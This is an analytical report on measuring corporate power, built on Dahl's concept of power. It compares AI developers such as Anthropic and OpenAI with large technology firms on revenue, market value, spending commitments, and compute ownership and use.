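# Measuring the power of AI developers and AI-run organisations against large technology firms

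## What power means for a company, and which organisations are compared

Corporate power is a company's ability to change what others do, including customers, suppliers, rivals and governments. Regulators and scholars have tried to measure it for more than a century, and are now trying to do the same for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Singh and Reuel (2025) write in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that these companies are beginning to rival states.

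Claims of this kind are hard to check because a company can look powerful on one measure and weak on another. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first listed its shares in November 2026, investors valued it at $1.8 trillion, more than half of Alphabet's $3.3 trillion, although its revenue was still a small fraction of Alphabet's. Both valuations are Bloomberg figures from *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Anthropic's valuation also depends on which shares one counts. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a total half a trillion dollars lower for the same day's close.

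### Power over someone

Most discussions of power start from the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl. In his 1957 article *The Concept of Power*, he proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". For example, a police officer who directs traffic into a side street has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who commands them to keep to the right does not, because they would have kept right anyway.

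Dahl measured the amount of A's power over B as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B does something after A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it when A does not act. If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president, and 0.1 without one, the president's power in that matter is 0.3. When the two probabilities are equal, A has no power. M can also be negative, as in Dahl's example of a son who would have stayed at home but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn.

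A figure for a company's power means little without the base, means and scope of that power and the number of actors it affects. Suppose an AI developer wants the software companies that build on its models to replace an old model with a newer one. Its base is the resources it could draw on, here the models and the servers that run them. Its means are how it uses that base, here by giving notice that the old model will stop working on a given date. The scope is the part of the customers' behaviour that the notice affects, which includes which model they run but not whom they hire. If 20% of them would have switched that quarter anyway and 95% switch after the notice, the degree of power (Dahl's "amount") is the difference, 0.75. The developer's power also depends on how many companies the notice affects, which might be forty or forty thousand.

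An account of power also has to include costs. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Baldwin credits the economist John Harsanyi with adding them to the analysis in 1962, and complains that later writers neglected them. In the example, the developer loses some customers to rivals and some goodwill among those who stay. Each customer has to rewrite and retest its software or pay to move to another supplier. The expense of moving matters most, because if changing suppliers takes an afternoon, the developer can demand very little, even though nearly every customer complied with this request.

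A company can also get its way without acting. A start-up may drop a product because it expects a large AI developer to build the same feature into its chatbot. Dahl's 1957 formula is poorly suited to such cases because it is based on comparing what happens with and without some act by A. According to Baldwin, Dahl revised the definition in 1976 so that the change in B's behaviour follows from A's preferences, which made anticipated reactions like this one easier to include. In this later sense, "power over" is one actor's ability to change what another does in the direction the first wants.

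Two actors' power can be ranked only by comparing how they affect similar responses from similar people. Dahl could get ten students to attend a Friday examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students parking near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought it impossible to say who had more power, because no valid scale combines scope, number of people and change in probability. One can therefore ask whether Anthropic or Alphabet has more influence over which coding tool programmers use, but such a comparison can't show which company is more powerful overall.

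Dahl had evidence that a ranking by power changes with the subject. With two colleagues he ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. Only three senators reached the top group on both foreign policy and tax and economic policy. Senator Magnuson, who tied for first place on foreign policy, came near the bottom on tax. The researchers had no record of what the senators did before each vote, so they measured influence from the votes themselves. A senator who merely guessed the winning side and joined it would therefore have looked influential, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A company that endorses a law once its passage is certain will look influential for the same reason.

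### Agendas and wants

Dahl's best-known study, *Who Governs?* (1961), examined decisions in New Haven on redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and found that different people had the most influence in each. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected a year later that counting successful proposals overlooks the ability to keep a proposal from coming up. An AI developer that persuades a committee chair never to schedule a hearing on mandatory safety tests has exercised power that won't appear in any voting record. In 1974 Steven Lukes added another "face" of power, shaping what people want so that they never object. A chatbot that gradually led its users to regard constant data collection as normal would be an example.

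Baldwin argues that Dahl's definition covered these cases all along and that the critics were actually attacking one of the six working measures in the New Haven book. He seems right about the definition, since the committee chair did something that the chair would not otherwise have done. Lukes has conceded that the 1957 concept is broad enough, though he thinks it too broad to guide research. But the critics are still right that anyone who measures political power by counting bills won and lost will miss the issues that never became bills.

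Power that works by shaping what people want is even harder to demonstrate. Lukes relied partly on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in Gary, Indiana, a steel town where workers put up with foul air. Baldwin points out that Lukes assumed, in passing, that cleaner air would not have meant fewer jobs. If it would have, the workers may have preferred wages to clean air. It would be similarly hard to tell whether a town welcomed a large data centre because the company had influenced local opinion or because residents had decided they wanted the tax revenue.

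### Resources are not yet influence

Dahl described the base of power as inert. It does nothing until its owner exploits it, and even then the other side may not respond. Holsti similarly argues in *The Concept of Power in the Study of International Relations* that writers who equate a country's power with its armed forces are describing its military capability, not its influence. For an AI developer, money, chips, data and users are the equivalent of armed forces. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion through its listing and a private sale of shares, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). That sum can pay for many chips, engineers and lobbyists, but whether any customer or regulator then behaves differently has to be established separately.

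Comparisons between companies and countries often infer power from wealth alone. Singh and Reuel note that Google, Amazon and OpenAI have valuations above the gross domestic product (GDP) of many small countries, and infer that the companies can bargain and influence markets outside the usual trade agreements. But a valuation estimates what a company's whole future is worth, whereas GDP measures a single year's output, so the comparison overstates the company's relative size. Even a sound comparison of wealth would not show which side gives way to the other.

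The argument from dependence is better because it at least identifies whom a company could influence and how. The technology industry contributed 17.7% of Singapore's GDP in 2024, so the government has reason to listen when a large employer talks of leaving. But that percentage covers the whole industry, so it overstates what any one company could take away by leaving.

The capability of an AI model is also a resource. A developer whose model writes excellent software or proves a difficult theorem gains power over somebody only if somebody acts differently as a result. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* calls this relational kind of power "distributive power", meaning who has power over whom and over what. Two parties can have this power over each other at the same time. In Singh and Reuel's account, a government can restrict chip exports or withhold electricity from a developer, while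 the developer can keep the details of its models secret or threaten to relocate. A gain for one is not necessarily a loss for the other, because the two can also strengthen each other, for instance when a state subsidises a company that supplies its surveillance systems.

Resources are still worth measuring. Dahl thought studies of them indispensable, because differences in resources very probably lead to differences in response, and responses are hard to observe directly. He had to use a substitute measure even for the Senate, which is unusually well documented. Negotiations between an AI developer and a cloud provider, or between either of them and a minister, leave far less of a public record. Most available figures on AI companies therefore describe bases (revenue, chips, users) or means (lobbying, pricing), and are best treated as evidence of how much influence a company could have.

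### Economic, informational and political power

Sorting corporate power by the behaviour it changes is useful because a company can use the same resource for several purposes. Economic power is the ability to influence the behaviour of customers, suppliers, workers, investors or rivals through money, prices or control over something they need. Its most studied form is market power, a firm's ability to keep prices above cost, or offer worse terms than competition would allow, without losing its customers.

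Informational power is the ability to change what people know, believe or pay attention to. A company can have it because it holds data that others lack, or because it runs the services through which people learn things, such as a search engine or a chatbot. Political power is the ability to change what governments and legislatures do, including what they leave undone, without governing directly. Singh and Reuel recall that the British East India Company had a private army and collected taxes. Today's technology companies do neither, so their political power depends on influencing governments.

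Singh and Reuel divide power differently, into political, economic and technical mechanisms, with infrastructure, computing resources and the innovation process under the technical heading. That suits their purpose of listing the means of power that states and companies use. It works less well for comparing companies, because computing capacity is a base that can support any kind of power. A developer with scarce chips might charge more for access to its models, train an assistant that millions of people consult for news, or offer computing capacity to a ministry that badly wants it. Counting the chips as a separate kind of power, alongside the influence they make possible, would count the same advantage twice.

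### The organisations, and where each one ends

This report compares AI developers with six large technology firms: Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Nvidia. AI developers are companies, or divisions of companies, that train general-purpose AI models. The leading examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The two groups already overlap in market value. In Bloomberg's list after Anthropic's first day of trading, five of the six technology firms held the top five places, but Anthropic ranked seventh and Meta was outside the top ten.

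The remaining kind is the AI-run organisation, in which AI agents make most of the operating decisions. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or a payment card. The organisation is fully autonomous when no human approves those decisions. Approval can be an empty formality, though. Dahl describes a company whose president announces every new policy and is obeyed at once, but the head of sales turns out to have proposed each policy to him beforehand. Dahl asks who runs that company. The same question arises when an AI agent proposes the policies, and the organisation chart no longer shows who decides.

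Dahl limited power to relations among people and "human aggregates", so applying his concept to a company without human decision-makers extends it. His measure M still applies, because it compares what B does with and without A's action, and Dahl was explicit that it does not depend on A's intent. The later definition refers to what A wants, but the agents' goal can stand in for a preference. One can then measure how far an AI-run shop changes what its suppliers do without first settling whether the software wants anything as a person does.

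A more immediate difficulty is deciding where each organisation ends. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so it has no share price of its own, and it can use Alphabet's data centres and reach people through Alphabet's products. As a model developer, it is similar to Anthropic and competes with it directly. But market value and lobbying are most naturally measured for Alphabet as a whole, and most of what is counted then has nothing to do with DeepMind. An analyst who switches between DeepMind and Alphabet from one measure to the next can make either side of the comparison look stronger.

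OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, but their boundaries are also unclear. Both rent computing capacity from firms whose AI products compete with theirs, so the same data centre can be counted as a resource of both its owner and its tenant. Constantin reports that Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the buyers in Anthropic's $26 billion private share sale. Three of the firms Anthropic is measured against therefore own part of it, and adding its market value to theirs would count that part twice.

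## Revenue, profit and market value

Listed companies publish accounts every quarter, so money is the base of power with the fullest public record. Even so, Anthropic's size relative to Alphabet depends heavily on the measure used. In late 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 13% of Alphabet's, its market value was between 40% and 55% of Alphabet's, and its contracted future spending was 83% of Alphabet's.

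### What each figure measures

Revenue is the value of what a company sold during a period. Alphabet's was $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Operating profit is revenue minus wages, electricity, rented computers and other running costs, and Alphabet's was $40.6 billion.

Net profit also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of investments, so it is currently a poor guide to AI companies. Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the same quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) attributes $21.9 billion of expense mainly to convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value with the company, and accounting rules treat that rise as an expense, so much of the loss arose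 because investors valued Anthropic more highly. Alphabet's net profit fell by 24% even though its operating profit rose by 30%, largely because its shareholdings lost value after gaining a year earlier.

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Suppose a company pays $6 billion for servers that should last six years. Its free cash flow drops by $6 billion at once, but it charges only about $1 billion a year against profit. This is the main reason Alphabet had a large operating profit but a free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion in the same quarter. Its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that about 65% of Alphabet's technical investment went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. A $5.2 billion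 European fine also reduced free cash flow.

The difference in timing matters when one company owns its computers and another rents them. Rent reduces Anthropic's profit immediately, whereas a firm that is quickly buying servers records most of the expense later. Operating profit therefore makes Alphabet look somewhat stronger than it would if both companies rented. Capital expenditure, by contrast, leaves out capacity that a developer uses but doesn't own.

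Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. It reflects what investors think the company's future profits are worth today. Future commitments are purchases and leases that a company has agreed to by contract but not yet paid for.

### The third quarter of 2026

Revenue, operating profit and capital expenditure below are for July to September 2026, and market values are from the close of trading on 19 November. All amounts are in billions of US dollars. Alphabet is the benchmark for revenue and profit, and the figures for its peers Microsoft, Amazon and Meta cover capital expenditure and market value.

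| Company | Revenue | Operating profit | Capital expenditure | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17.0 | −0.6 | – | 1,300–1,800, depending on the share count |
| OpenAI | 10 | about −14 | – | not listed |
| Alphabet | 127.6 | 40.6 | 51.4 | 3,300 |
| Microsoft | – | – | 45.2 | 3,700 |
| Amazon | – | – | 78.7 | 2,800 |
| Meta | – | – | 34.9 | no more than 1,700 |

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives Anthropic's results, taken from its share prospectus. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives Microsoft's capital expenditure, and Fitzgerald collected the figures for the other three firms. The four firms' capital expenditure totalled more than $210 billion in the quarter, about twelve times Anthropic's revenue. The market values are from Bloomberg's list in the Deccan Chronicle, which gives only an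 upper limit for Meta of $1.7 trillion, the value of the tenth company on the list.

Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts OpenAI's loss at 24 times Anthropic's but warns that the two companies' accounting differs. The multiple is so large mainly because Anthropic's loss was close to zero. A quarter earlier, Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million, so the ratio would have been meaningless. Adjusted results, which leave out items such as pay in shares, give a more informative comparison. The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for OpenAI in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), while Anthropic had an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion. Companies choose what to adjust for, so the $13 billion gap is approximate, but it is much too wide for accounting choices alone to explain.

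Price changes are better evidence of market power than profit margins. Alphabet kept 32 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, while Anthropic lost 3 cents. But a high margin can come from low costs rather than market power, and a company that spends heavily to grow can have a low margin even when its customers have nowhere else to go. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may explain this. If so, Anthropic has limited power over what its customers pay, although cheaper computing could have produced the same reductions.

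### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. According to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), the company also increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million, and the price valued it at $1.5 trillion. In a $26 billion private sale, seven business partners paid the same price for non-voting shares.

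The total raised grew after trading began because the banks running the sale used their right to buy another 147 million shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Joins Direxion’s Trillions ETF* (2026) gives a final total of $119.5 billion before expenses, up from $107.3 billion on the first day. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares.

The money Anthropic raised equals 8% of its $1.5 trillion valuation. The rest comes from applying the same price to shares that nobody sold that day, so Anthropic can't spend it. A high share price still helps a company pay staff, buy other companies or raise more money by issuing shares. For a business with large bills ahead, this ability to use shares as funding is probably the most important thing that market value measures. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, notes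 that the offering let Anthropic raise money without adding to its $6.2 billion of debt when borrowing had become more expensive.

Published market values also differ because they use different share counts. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) describes the $1.5 trillion as "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees with options. At $83 each, that implies about 18 billion shares. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gives a market value of $1.58 trillion at $121.04 a share on 3 December, which implies only about 13 billion shares.

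Whether Anthropic is larger than Meta depends on which share count is used. On 3 December MarketWatch valued Meta at $1.63 trillion, slightly more than Anthropic. With 18 billion shares, Anthropic would have been worth about $2.2 trillion, well above Meta. The usual market values for established firms count only existing shares, so the smaller share count gives the fairer comparison. On that basis, Anthropic closed its first day at about 40% of Alphabet's value.

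Market value changes much faster than a company's power over others. Anthropic's shares closed below $83 on 25 November and then rose by nearly 50% in six trading sessions, adding about half a trillion dollars to its market value. Part of the demand came from index funds, which have to buy a share once it joins the index they follow. Chittum reports that Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value in one day in October after its revenue fell short of analysts' forecasts. Its cloud revenue had just doubled, and nothing suggests that advertisers or governments found it easier to refuse Alphabet the next day.

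OpenAI has no daily share price because it is not publicly listed, and it does not plan to list before 2027. As of June, its last valuation was $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026). A private valuation is based on a price the company agrees with a limited group of investors, and it can stay in use for months after conditions change. Pejic doubts that a listing would value OpenAI at close to the $1.25 trillion it was more recently seeking.

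### Annualised revenue and sales through partners

News reports on AI developers often quote annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Fortune reported that Anthropic's had reached $47 billion in May 2026. This is close to four times the $11.6 billion that Anthropic booked for the second quarter, or $46.4 billion. But the company had booked only about $16 billion in the first half of the year.

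The two kinds of figure are fairly close for a company growing by 25% a year, but very different for one growing more than tenfold. Comparing Anthropic's $47 billion with Alphabet's revenue for the previous calendar year would compare one company's best month with another's average month. Quarterly booked revenue avoids this problem because both companies report it for the same three months.

A developer's reported revenue also depends on how it counts sales made through partners. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a developer's model through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $30. Under gross counting, the developer records $100 of revenue and a $30 cost. Under net counting, it records $70 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way, but its revenue is over 40% higher under gross counting.

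In September 2026, news outlets widely quoted OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that this figure counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. Without that adjustment, annualised revenue was about $50 billion.

This makes a simple comparison between the two developers less reliable. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is 70% more than OpenAI's $10 billion. But if partner sales made up the same proportion of OpenAI's business in that quarter as in the annualised figures, OpenAI's revenue would be about $14 billion under Anthropic's method, and Anthropic's lead would shrink to roughly 20%.

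### When Anthropic's revenue might equal Alphabet's

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. If it continued at that rate, and Alphabet's revenue stayed where it was, the number of quarters needed to draw level would be

n = ln(127.6 ÷ 17.0) ÷ ln(1.47) ≈ 5.2

The first logarithm measures how far behind Anthropic is (a factor of 7.5), and the second measures how much of that distance it covers each quarter. Alphabet also grew by 25% over the past year. Subtracting a quarter of ln(1.25) from the denominator accounts for this and gives 6.1 quarters, so Anthropic would catch up in the first half of 2028.

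The arithmetic is correct, but the result is not much use as a forecast because it depends almost entirely on the growth rate. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic grew by 144%. The same calculation done then would have used that rate, which closes the present gap in only about 2.4 quarters. GIC, a Singaporean state investor that backed Anthropic, described growth of more than tenfold a year over three years. That is about 78% a quarter, which falls between the other two rates.

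Growth might also keep slowing. If each quarter's growth rate were about a third of the one before, as happened between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue would level off at around $21 billion a quarter, a sixth of Alphabet's today. Two growth rates are too few to establish either this pattern or steady growth of 47%. At a constant 20% a quarter, which would be extraordinary for most companies of this size, Anthropic would take about four years to catch up.

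Anthropic's growth is less encouraging in dollars than in percentages. Its quarterly revenue rose by nearly $7 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Alphabet's rose by an average of about $6.4 billion a quarter over the past year. If both companies kept adding those amounts, the gap between their quarterly revenues would slowly widen.

Anthropic's contracts provide another check on the 47% growth rate. Growing that fast each quarter would bring in about $195 billion over the next four quarters, a period for which the company has roughly $70 billion of contracted purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. In the third quarter it spent $17.5 billion to earn $17.0 billion. To keep growing at 47% a quarter, it would need to find much more capacity or earn far more from each chip. Either is possible, given how quickly the cost of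 running models can fall, but the calculation implicitly assumes that at least one will happen.

### Spending already promised

Future commitments show both what a company has secured and what it will owe. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments, equal to about 53 quarters, or 13 years, of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Alphabet's commitments are larger, at $1.08 trillion, but equal about eight and a half quarters of its revenue. Fitzgerald breaks Alphabet's total into $924 billion of purchases and $152 billion of other obligations, mostly leases that have not begun.

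The figure of 53 quarters overstates the immediate strain on Anthropic. EconoTimes reports that $447.5 billion, about half of the total, falls due by the end of 2030, and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Spread evenly over the 17 quarters to the end of 2030, the $447.5 billion comes to about $26 billion a quarter, roughly one and a half times current quarterly revenue. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow to cover that, but much more slowly than 47% a quarter.

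Parts of the total are also uncertain. About $213.8 billion comes from agreements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met, and leaving these out reduces the 53 quarters to 40. Anthropic also expects to pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion under computing agreements that have no fixed price, and adding this to the full total would raise the 53 quarters to 62 or 63.

The $69.8 billion due within twelve months is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its present rate. The company had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale added about $118 billion. It can therefore pay what is due in the next year, but it could not pay that much annually for many years without growing or raising more money.

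*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has a revenue backlog of $567.7 billion, work that customers have contracted for but Alphabet has not yet delivered. Anthropic, by contrast, earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from services that charge by use, which customers can usually cut back more easily. Some of Anthropic's own contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. If demand fell, the commitments that now give it access to scarce chips would become its largest problem. Alphabet has taken on similar risks, including $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment.

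### Comparing companies with countries

Revenue, like a country's GDP and unlike market value, covers a definite period. But it is still a flawed match for GDP because it counts the same money repeatedly as it passes from company to company.

Suppose a design studio's customers pay $100 for its work. The studio pays $60 of that to an AI developer, which pays $40 to a cloud provider. For simplicity, the cloud provider buys nothing from other businesses. The three companies have a combined revenue of $200, but GDP rises by only $100, the value of the final product. The companies' value added, which is their revenue minus what they buy from other businesses, also totals $100, with $40 from the studio, $20 from the developer and $40 from the cloud provider.

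AI developers look much smaller when measured by value added because much of their revenue goes to suppliers of computing capacity. If Anthropic spent half of its third-quarter revenue on goods and services from other companies, its value added would have been about $8.5 billion. Alphabet's operating profit, which is only part of its value added, was almost five times that.

*The Tech Oligarchy That Isn't*, written by the Washington think tank ITIF early in Donald Trump's second presidency, argues that critics exaggerate the power of large technology firms. It quotes an estimate by The Economist that these firms together make up just over 3% of the US economy, and contrasts this with John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune equalled 1.5% of GDP in 1937. But a fortune is accumulated wealth, so the contrast repeats the mistake of comparing market value with GDP. On an equivalent measure, Apple, Microsoft,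 Nvidia, Alphabet and Amazon had a combined market value of $18.4 trillion on 19 November 2026, more than half of a year's US GDP.

The 3% figure is a much better guide to how much of the country's output these firms produce, although they have grown quickly since ITIF wrote. It is weaker evidence of their power, because a company with a small share of GDP can still control something its customers need. In October 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. When computing capacity is that scarce, customers have little room to bargain.

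## Computing capacity: who owns it, who uses it and who controls it

Every AI developer needs compute, the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. Developers use it for research, training and answering users' requests, and a chip doing one of these can't do another at the same time. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute". A developer with more chips can sell more and train better models, which bring in money for still more chips. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, call this the compute feedback loop.

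Compute is a source of power, but it is often hard to tell who holds that power. One company may own a chip while another uses it, and their contract determines who can reassign it. At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and OpenAI owned almost none, yet OpenAI may have been using slightly more than Google DeepMind.

### Counting chips and finding their owners

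No company publishes a full list of its chips. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. It starts by using suppliers' reported revenue and analysts' research to estimate how many chips of each type were delivered by suppliers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which supplies Google's own TPU chips).

Epoch AI then converts different chips to one unit, the H100-equivalent. It divides the highest number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, so each counts as about two-thirds of an H100-equivalent.

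Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Chips that a developer rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's. Since the sales and each buyer's share are uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. It reports the median and a 90% interval, which leaves out the highest 5% and the lowest 5% of results.

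Epoch AI estimates that the five largest US hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, around 5 million H100-equivalents out of about 20 million worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up almost 4 million of Google's total. Meta owned about 2.3 million, which leaves roughly 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad.

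### From electricity to chips in use

Use is harder to estimate than ownership, and the method depends on what each company has disclosed. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts with the electricity drawn by the company's computing capacity, which OpenAI reported as 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 gigawatts a year earlier.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power capacity into H100-equivalents. An H100, with its share of the server and networking equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt can run roughly 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so one megawatt provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. The estimate for OpenAI therefore depends on how many of its chips were newer models. Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia had been selling about a quarter earlier,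 and estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which at the hourly prices of the time implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. This matches the estimate based on power capacity, and since the two methods share few inputs, their agreement is fairly good evidence. The main remaining doubt is whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, which would mean OpenAI had fewer chips. Epoch AI gives that a 10% chance.

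The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The estimate starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure that OpenAI, a rival, gave its own investors in a memo. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many cheaper chips, which could help explain the gap. Known sites support the memo's figure. By the end of 2025, an Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses held about 200,000 more. Adding the Google and Nvidia chips that Anthropic rents makes Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.19 million plausible.

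For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI works downwards from what Google owns. It estimates that 69% of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025, or 3.42 million H100-equivalents, because the rest had been sold but not yet installed. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Some of that half still runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and Epoch AI puts DeepMind's part of it at 35%. It attributes 57% of the other half to DeepMind, with advertising, search and other products using the remainder. This gives

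3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million,

which is close to the published median of 1.58 million. Epoch AI is open about the guesswork in the 35% and 57%, and they are the main reason its range for DeepMind is so wide.

Delays between the sale of chips and their operation also affect each company's share of the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that if chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. If they take two quarters, only 12 million were. The two estimates differ so much because the world's stock tripled in 2025, so many of the chips had been sold recently. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were 11% of the running stock if installation takes one quarter and 15% if it takes two.

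### How the ranking changes

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 in millions of H100-equivalents. The ownership figures include all chips sold to a company, except that SpaceX's figure includes only chips running at its two main sites. The use figures include only chips in operation.

| Company and its AI lab | Owned | Used by the lab, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
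| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | about 5 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | about 2.3 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceX (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | about 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |

The usage figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The explorer's documentation gives a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000, and allows for a one-in-three chance that part of a new cluster was already running.

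OpenAI ranks near the bottom by computing capacity owned but first by capacity used, though its lead over DeepMind is slight. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is roughly a 60% chance that OpenAI was ahead. Its lead over Anthropic is much more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money. The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than 40% of the 16 million probably in operation. Cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media probably used much of the rest.

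The comparison also depends on whether one measures DeepMind or Alphabet. Alphabet had about twice as many H100-equivalents running as OpenAI and could move some of them from other products to DeepMind. To add capacity, OpenAI would first have to find a company willing to rent it more.

These estimates are now almost a year old. Epoch AI last updated them in *Leading AI companies* in September 2026 but added no newer count for the labs. More recent evidence points to very rapid growth. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and the Indiana campus grew by around 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of the year. Adding these two increases to the December median gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents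 by the middle of 2026. The true figure was probably higher, because Anthropic also rented part of a second SpaceX site and more chips from Google.

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If that spending tripled its capacity, OpenAI would end the year with more than 5 million H100-equivalents. Google's supply is growing too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter alone, although some of these chips are for Anthropic. Google is the largest owner of computing capacity, but it still agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October.

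### Why a lease is not control

Controlling compute means being able to decide what the chips do, and for how long. A tenant usually decides what runs on the chips from day to day, and the lease determines how long it can do so.

Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1 but has weak control over it. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports that either company could end the original agreement with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the original terms with later ones, which cover more capacity, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all of it. Neither company can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. SpaceX could still take back the first block of capacity by early April 2027. Much of the replacement capacity Anthropic has arranged will not have arrived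 by then, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, also said that the company "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity (Fortune, 2026). The companies' press release did not mention this right, so its legal force is uncertain. Even without it, SpaceX can end the lease on three months' notice.

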